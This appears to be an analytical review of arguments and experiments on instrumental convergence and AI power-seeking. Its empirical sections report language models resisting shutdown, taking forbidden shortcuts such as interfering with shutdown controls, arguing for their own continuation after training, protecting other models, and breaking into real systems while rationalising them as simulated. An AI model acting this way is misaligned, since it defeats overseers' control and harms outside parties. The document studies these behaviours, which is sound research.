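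To illustrate inclusion, suppose one position lets an agent choose outcome *a* or *b*, and another lets it choose *a*, *b* or *c*. The larger position cannot be worse by the agent's standards, because it offers everything in the smaller one. If ties between outcomes are negligible, a third of random agents like *c* most and strictly prefer the larger position. The other two thirds are indifferent between the positions, and if they choose at random, half of them will also take the larger one. Two thirds of all agents therefore choose more power. Tarsney's proof generalizes this by showing that, for any lottery outside the smaller set, there is a nonzero chance that a random agent would prefer it to everything in the set.

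In this example most agents choose more power, but only a third of them have a reason to. The indifferent agents get the same result either way. Strict convergence is therefore compatible with most agents having no reason to prefer the more powerful position.

Interiority is more demanding. Suppose one position lets an agent raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 0.5, with the others at 0.25 each, and another lets it raise the probability to 0.6, with the others at 0.2 each. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better in the second position. This holds in general because the agent can take its favorite lottery from the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power could have this effect, but concedes that this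 involves quite a bit of idealization.

Inclusion fits survival and free information, two other items usually found on lists of convergent means. An agent that survives could do nothing, and Tarsney argues that it could then get roughly the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. On these assumptions, neither survival nor free information removes any lotteries from the agent's options. But real choices usually close off some possibilities that the alternatives would leave open, so Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options.

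Relabeling the outcomes allows more comparisons, because they then depend on how wide a range of lotteries an agent has and not on which outcomes the lotteries involve. But the result is weaker. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other gives outcome 2 a 2/3 chance. After relabeling, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus another. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, agents with the opposite preference go down, and the two kinds are equally common. The additional lottery helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

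With permuted interiority, the wider range of options leads some agents to choose the act that offers it. Suppose one act leads to a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, and another leads to a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. An agent that prefers both 3 and 4 to 1 and 2 will take the coin toss, so not all agents converge. But if the four utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, 17 in 24 agents, or about 71 percent, will prefer the choice.

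### How much an agent would risk for it

Absolute convergence concerns how many agents prefer more power and not how strongly they prefer it. Tarsney describes a choice that separates the two. An agent can accept a less powerful position, or take a gamble that leads to a bad outcome with probability *p* and to a more powerful position otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if

*p* × u(bad) + (1 − *p*) × u(more) > u(less).

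Rearranging this gives the greatest risk that the agent should run:

*p* < (u(more) − u(less)) / (u(more) − u(bad)).

This fraction measures the weight of the agent's reason to seek power, since it shows what it would take to outweigh that reason. It also does not depend on the utility scale, so doubling every utility or adding 10 to each leaves it the same.

| More power | Less power | Bad outcome | Greatest risk worth running |
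|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| 0.501 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/501, or about 0.2% |
| 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/101, or about 1% |

All three agents prefer more power, but the second would give it up to avoid a risk of one in 500. If every agent were like the second, power would still be absolutely convergent, because each of them would choose it when it carried no risk. Tarsney rightly says that any agent will run some risk for power in the sense of interiority if the risk is small enough, but the definition sets no lower limit on how small that risk may be. For power in the sense of inclusion, agents that have no use for the additional lotteries would run no risk.

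The third row shows that the measure depends on what the agent stands to lose. A reason too weak to justify risking destruction may justify risking a minor setback, so an observer cannot give one figure for how strongly an agent wants power without saying what the agent would have to risk.

### When power is absolute

Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking of positions can cover every possible pair. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets an agent eliminate any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest (1/4 versus 1/12). An agent that would be satisfied with all but one of the outcomes has higher expected utility in the first position, while an agent that would be satisfied with only one has higher expected utility in the second.

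| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 1/4, or 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. The position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common. So whichever position we called more powerful, some ways of generating goals would make agents more likely to choose the other position.

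This problem disappears for absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an expected utility maximizer, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts more about an AI that has a good chance of controlling almost everything than about one that has rivals of similar strength. Tarsney adds two exceptions, for agents that already expect to do very well without power and for those that would have to give up a great deal to get it.

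A simple calculation shows how much the first exception matters. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the value it can expect without trying is equally likely to be anything in between. Almost every such agent would rather have absolute power. But if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, it is worthwhile only for the 10 percent of agents whose alternative is worth less than 0.1. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research because they need further assumptions about how agents get their goals. Tarsney also remarks that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

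Absolute power in this sense does not have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not defer to one another.

### An earlier theorem about "most" goals

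Formal work on this question began in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. The paper examines which moves are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards.

There are infinitely many ways to assign rewards, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start with one assignment and consider every way of redistributing the same rewards among the states. In their sense, most reward functions favor one move over another if, for every starting assignment, at least as many redistributions favor the first move as favor the second.

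Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards for the four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them, and 6 give shutdown the highest reward, so the other 18 favor avoiding it. The general proof applies when one move leads to a copy of everything that another leads to, and perhaps more. Whenever an assignment of rewards favors the smaller set of possibilities, swapping the rewards of matching states produces an assignment that favors the larger set. At least as many assignments therefore favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

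The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the redistributions favor avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this minimum to three quarters for a small environment from the earlier paper. They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal.

The theorem applies to any single state in which an agent could remain forever, not just shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that it also implies that a robot will tend not to idle permanently in one particular spot in the middle of a room. Unlike that spot, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so an agent that prefers to end up somewhere else has to avoid entering it.

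Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from then on, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. But an option with more power in this sense is not always optimal for most reward functions. Suppose nine agents would each gain 1 by going left and a tenth would gain 100 by going right. Going right has the higher average value, yet nine of the ten should go left. Turner and colleagues give their own example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

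They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post that presented the results, has carried a note since May 2023 calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The note's main criticism is that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

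### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity, and then challenges the counting method. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 97 states and there are three other places to settle, then 97 percent of the ways to assign any hundred different rewards to these hundred states put the highest reward in Dreamland. By the reasoning that led to the shutdown result, most agents would go there and stay.

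Thorstad sees two possible responses. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and value them alike, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. Shutdown is a single state only because the modeler chose to describe it that way.

The second response is more plausible, for the same reason that Gillen's larger edits seem better than small ones. A defender of the shutdown result could accept it and say that the futures open to an agent that keeps running differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas one sheep is much like another. That seems right for goals such as calculating pi. But this defense replaces a theorem about all reward functions with a claim about the goals agents are likely to have.

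Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would produce someone who prefers robbery, but that does not mean he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, only 6 of the 24 rearrangements rank helping first. The other 18 favor a crime, but this does not make him more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of an AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training.

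The objection applies only to using the theorem to predict what a trained system will do, not to the theorem itself. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that some redistributions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though this may be hard.

### From a verdict in a model to a verdict in the world

An option that is best in a model may not be best for a real agent who cares about something the model leaves out. In Gallow's example, an agent can choose between several acts that would each bring about a particular world for certain and one act that might bring about any of those worlds. In a small world decision, no desires could make the uncertain act better than all the certain ones. But in a grand world decision, the agent might enjoy not knowing what the future holds, and the uncertain act could then be best.

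Gallow observes that many formal studies of convergence, including that of Turner and colleagues, assume small worlds. Two of Tarsney's four senses of power also require them. If a more powerful position includes every lottery in a less powerful one, the agent must be able to reach the same outcomes from either position. It cannot do so in a grand world, where calculating a million digits of pi after seizing a data center is a different outcome from calculating them without seizing one. An agent may care about the difference. Even absolute power has this limit, because an agent that has taken control of the world cannot bring about a history in which it never took control.

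Tarsney accepts that absolute convergence fails if agents can have preferences about their own actions, since an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that the weaker forms may survive, because someone who does not know an agent's goals should consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion to it. This is reasonable, but the remaining bias toward power would be tiny if the gain from power were small and agents' feelings about seeking it varied widely.

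The gain is the same whether or not the model includes such feelings, so the reason to seek power carries over from the small world to the grand one, where other considerations can outweigh it. In Davidson's terms, the small world result is that seeking power is better so far as the listed outcomes go. An observer would need further grounds to reach an unconditional verdict, either that the agent cares about little else or that the gain is too large for its other concerns to matter.

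Gallow's grand world results, which include the agent's attitudes to its own acts, still describe only what a random agent would do in a given decision. Gallow can assign probabilities to an agent's desires but knows of no natural way to assign them to the decisions it might face. How often real agents will face a choice like waiting for a better prize, or one like Russian roulette, depends on the circumstances in which people put them.

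## From the balance of reasons to what an agent does

Suppose that an agent calculating digits of pi has most reason, on balance, to seize a data center. To predict that it will, an observer must also assume that the agent recognizes the relevant reasons, weighs them correctly and acts on the result. If the balance favors seizure for 80 percent of agents, and 90 percent of those that reach each step complete it, about 58 percent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will seize a data center because the balance favors it. Some of the other 20 percent may also try to seize one because they overlook a drawback or mistake a decoy for a working data center.

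### Acting against one's own verdict

People sometimes conclude that one act is best and then do another. On Davidson's definition, quoted in Tavares da Silva (2020), someone acts incontinently if they do one thing while holding that another available course is better on the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes Joseph, who freely and intentionally acts against his judgment that a certain option is better all things considered. The entry contrasts this with judging only that one option is healthier than another. Someone who eats cake while believing that fruit is healthier is not weak-willed if they think the pleasure is worth it. Similarly, an agent that leaves a useful data center alone acts against a pro tanto reason, but it is weak-willed only if it judged that seizing the center was better overall.

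Davidson's principle of continence tells agents to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. Davidson also holds that agents always act on what they judge to be better, which seems to make weakness of will impossible. Li (2014) explains in *Davidson on Actions* that the two ideas are compatible because a judgment about what all the reasons support is still conditional. A weak-willed agent bases its outright judgment on a competing consideration instead. For example, an agent might judge that seizing the data center is better given everything it knows, and that staying put is better so far as its instructions go. If it then concludes outright that staying put is better, it acts on its outright judgment but violates the principle of continence.

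The principle states what rationality requires, and agents can violate it. So an observer who knows an agent's verdict still needs grounds for thinking the agent will follow it.

### What greater intelligence changes

Bostrom partly supports the step from reasons to action by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely, other things being equal, to recognize its true instrumental reasons. But some of those reasons count against seeking power. Suppose an agent sees that it would gain 50 extra digits of pi from a data center and lose 10 by trying to get it, so it tries. A more intelligent agent also notices an alarm system that would make it lose a further 60 digits on average, so it leaves the data center alone. An even more intelligent agent finds a way around the alarm and goes ahead. The behavior reverses twice as the agents get better at working out what serves their goal.

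Intelligence has two effects in the example. The agent that noticed the alarm saw the existing reasons more clearly. The agent that got around the alarm changed the balance of reasons, because its attempt was less risky. Bostrom's argument that cheap space probes would make expansion worthwhile depends on this second effect. Recognizing reasons better, on its own, brings behavior closer to the verdict, whatever it is. It also exposes false reasons, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to waste effort on resources it cannot use.

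Intelligence also does not guarantee that an agent will act on its judgment about what it has most reason to do. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

An agent that acts on its all-things-considered verdict can still surprise observers because, as Bostrom warns, convergent reasons do not make specific actions predictable. Its plans might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena, or they might be benign. Bostrom thinks it might be possible to arrange circumstances so that an agent can best pursue resources and security by promoting human welfare. We can therefore correctly predict that an agent will pursue resources without knowing whether it will steal or earn them.

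### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

Most formal work on convergence assumes that weighing reasons correctly means maximizing expected utility. According to one defense that Tarsney reports, agents that do anything else are open to sure losses, and training or competition would eliminate them by penalizing those losses. Tarsney is skeptical and points to critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thorstad also cites Bales in remarking that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well modeled as optimizing goals.

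An agent can avoid some sure losses without having a utility function. Suppose an agent regards digits of pi and mathematical proofs as on a par, so that adding or removing a few digits does not make it prefer one to the other. It might swap 101 digits for a proof, then swap the proof for 100 digits, and end up one digit worse off. Although its preferences do not fit a single scale, it can prevent this loss by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than what it has already given up.

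This matters most where the reason to seek power is weak. Bostrom's argument that an agent would keep acquiring resources for tiny gains assumes that any increase in expected utility is enough to make the agent act. An agent that stops once its results are good enough could have the same weak reason and never act on it. It might still act on a strong reason, so doubts about maximization do not show that capable agents would not seek power.

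### Experiments with shutdown

Language models can act as agents when software lets them make and carry out plans. If such a system treats the usefulness of staying on as a pro tanto reason, we would expect it to resist shutdown more when staying on is more useful to its task, and less when stronger considerations count against staying on.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced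 this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the instruction said to comply even if this interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

These falls are what we would expect if the models were either weighing the task against the instruction or unsure which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues for the second explanation. The researchers recreated the setting and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

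| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

The statement about priority also eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning was that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. The researchers conclude that the setting provides little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. They allow for a mild preference for survival, and 1,000 successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

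The last row of the table fits an instrumental reason well, since staying on no longer helps with the task once it is finished, and the reason to stay on disappears. A commenter on the post argued that the models had recognized that avoiding shutdown was useful but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a "narrow" form of instrumental convergence, in which shutdown would interfere with the model's current task, is enough to explain the results. The researcher contrasted this with a general tendency to self-preservation produced by training, for which the experiment provides no evidence. The commenter answered that recognizing what helps with the current task is the kind of reasoning that leads to convergence, because survival helps with so many tasks.

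They agree that staying on served the assigned task, but the experiment does not show how the clearer instruction defeated that reason. The instruction may have outweighed the value of finishing the task, or it may have undercut the reason to stay on by implying that the math problems no longer mattered. An outweighed reason should still affect the choice between otherwise equal ways of complying. Researchers could therefore test which explanation is right by offering two acceptable ways to shut down, one of which saves the answers first. The strict measure could not detect a preference for that option because it counted saving the answers as a failure to comply.

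*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the original study covered a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. The study is much better evidence that some models resist shutdown in some situations than that models would resist in order to carry out something catastrophic.

### Usefulness, permission and stakes

A later experiment separated whether an act was useful from whether the rules allowed it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven workplace computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget without approval or interfering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rate varied across conditions of 210 runs each.

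| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it would not help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official procedure is blocked | 17.6% |

When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless cut the number of runs that included it from 17 to one. This is good evidence that usefulness affected behavior. The higher rate under permissive rules suggests that a prohibition normally counts against the shortcut. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, as we would expect if the reason for the shortcut is contrastive, since the shortcut has little advantage over a procedure that works but a large advantage over failing at the task.

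This interpretation is compatible with the finding that higher stakes had no effect. A more important task should give a stronger reason to complete it, but models completed about 99 percent of tasks when the official procedure was open. The shortcut could therefore add almost nothing to the chance of success, however much success mattered. A better test would raise the stakes while the official procedure is blocked, a condition the experiment did not include.

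Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In one blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the work unfinished. It may have had a reason to take the shortcut but a stronger reason to follow the rules, or the rules may have kept the shortcut from counting as an option at all. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, shortcuts in blocked tasks fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy. Giving the models a way to report the obstacle had the same effect by adding an alternative to the shortcut.

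*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a less clear pattern. It varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models, measuring how often they did things that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Six of the features were "strategic", such as a threat to the AI or a conflict between its goals and those of people, and should matter to an agent that acts on instrumental reasons. The other six, such as the date and the wording of general instructions, should not matter in that way. The two groups explained about equal shares of the variation in behavior.

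Goal conflict usually had the expected effect. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary by the government institute that ran the study, reports that it raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5, which would take a 10 percent rate to about 14 percent. But whether the act would achieve its intended result had only a small effect. This counts against the idea that the models were acting for the sake of results, because an act that cannot work serves no goal. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the scenarios often described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs but gave subtler clues about whether an act would work. The models may have missed those clues and so failed to recognise whether the act would work.

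The study also bears on Bostrom's claim about intelligence. Strategic features did not explain more of the behavior of more capable models, although there was some evidence that those models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Since none of the models comes close to the superintelligent agents Bostrom has in mind, this result is weak evidence against his claim. But it does suggest that each new generation of models will not necessarily respond more to instrumental reasons than the last.

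### Evidence that models discounted

An agent can have the information it needs to recognize an opposing reason and still fail to use it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. If the targets were real, the harm to their owners was a strong reason to stop.

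In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence the model had seen, one piece at a time, to separate copies of it, which judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognize the evidence in isolation, but its reasoning during the incident was biased towards continuing.

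Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, when the signs that the internet was real were made stronger, the model said it was real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but its actions did not change significantly. The model abandoned its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

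A reminder that other systems were off limits worked in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The difference is hard to explain as correct weighing of reasons, because a prohibition does not lose its force after three turns. The model's own continued activity probably made it less responsive to a reason it had already received.

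The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it significantly less likely to proceed, so the lack of authorization did count as a reason once the model had evidence of it. When Anthropic asked an internal research model, it usually said that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of the 225 responses where it said this, it carried on anyway, mostly by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its plans. This resembles weakness of will, but Davidson's definition requires an agent to believe that another course is better on the whole, and an agent that persuades itself that the obstacle is unreal has changed its verdict to suit what it was already doing.

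The reruns suggest that these were failures to register an opposing reason. If a model's only goal were to complete the exercise, harm to outsiders would give it no reason against the attack, and ignoring that harm would be no mistake. But Mythos 5 mostly stood down when a message told it unambiguously that it was on the real internet, and the internal research model stopped every time Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. Opus 4.7 did attack a company it knew to be real, but it was less willing to do so once it had signs that the attack was unauthorized. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. The incidents therefore show that a model can go much further than its instructions were meant to allow, even when it has no independent desire for power and the balance of its reasons does not favor what it does.

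### Reasons, habits and misread instructions

Behavior that an instrumental reason would explain may have another cause. *Model Incrimination* gives confusion as an example of a benign cause of worrying behavior. Training can also instill a habit that looks like instrumental reasoning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes further training on short dialogues in which a model argues against shutdown because shutdown would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work. Researchers then tested the trained models in 36 interactive scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and some models argued clearly for their own continuation. Because the dialogues had taught the models to cite instrumental reasons, a model's citing them is weak evidence that they caused its behavior.

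Models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this behavior. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing human patterns of loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires that the other model's survival be useful to the model protecting it.

The way researchers find such behavior can also make a threat's effect look larger than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researcher had selected a version that happened to produce an unusually high rate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025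 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behavior is. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

Controlled variations can still help distinguish the explanations, because each predicts different changes. The table gives the simplest predictions for a model that resists shutdown during a task.

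| Variation | Instrumental reason | Habit of resisting shutdown | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on no longer helps with the task | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance stops if no conflict remains |
| Staying on helps more, with the same instructions | Resistance increases | Little change | Little change |
| Instructions state clearly which one has priority | Resistance falls if the instruction has enough weight | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops |
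| The threat does not look like a shutdown | Resistance continues if the model sees the threat | Resistance falls | Little change |

No single row is decisive. For instance, a model with a habit of finishing tasks no matter what would behave much like one with an instrumental reason. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to prompts and settings were by far its most effective way to test explanations, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has altered. For example, a sentence saying that survival is useless also draws attention to survival. In one of the paper's cases, DeepSeek R1 deceived to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had written for it.

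A model's reasoning may also include the possibility that it is being tested. In a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply with the original shutdown message, its reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. More intelligence might not remove this difficulty. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent agent might assign a significant probability to living in a simulation, and that its instrumental reasons could then depend on what kind of simulation it expected.

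Demonstrating that a model acts on instrumental reasons would not establish that they are convergent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make this point about their own results, which concern usefulness for assigned tasks. To test convergence, researchers would have to give the same model many different final goals in otherwise identical settings, including some that extra resources would not serve. If the model gathered resources only when they helped, it would be responding to an instrumental reason, and the proportion of goals for which it did so would indicate how widely that reason prevails. A model that gathered them for every goal, even when they were useless, would more probably be acting from habit.
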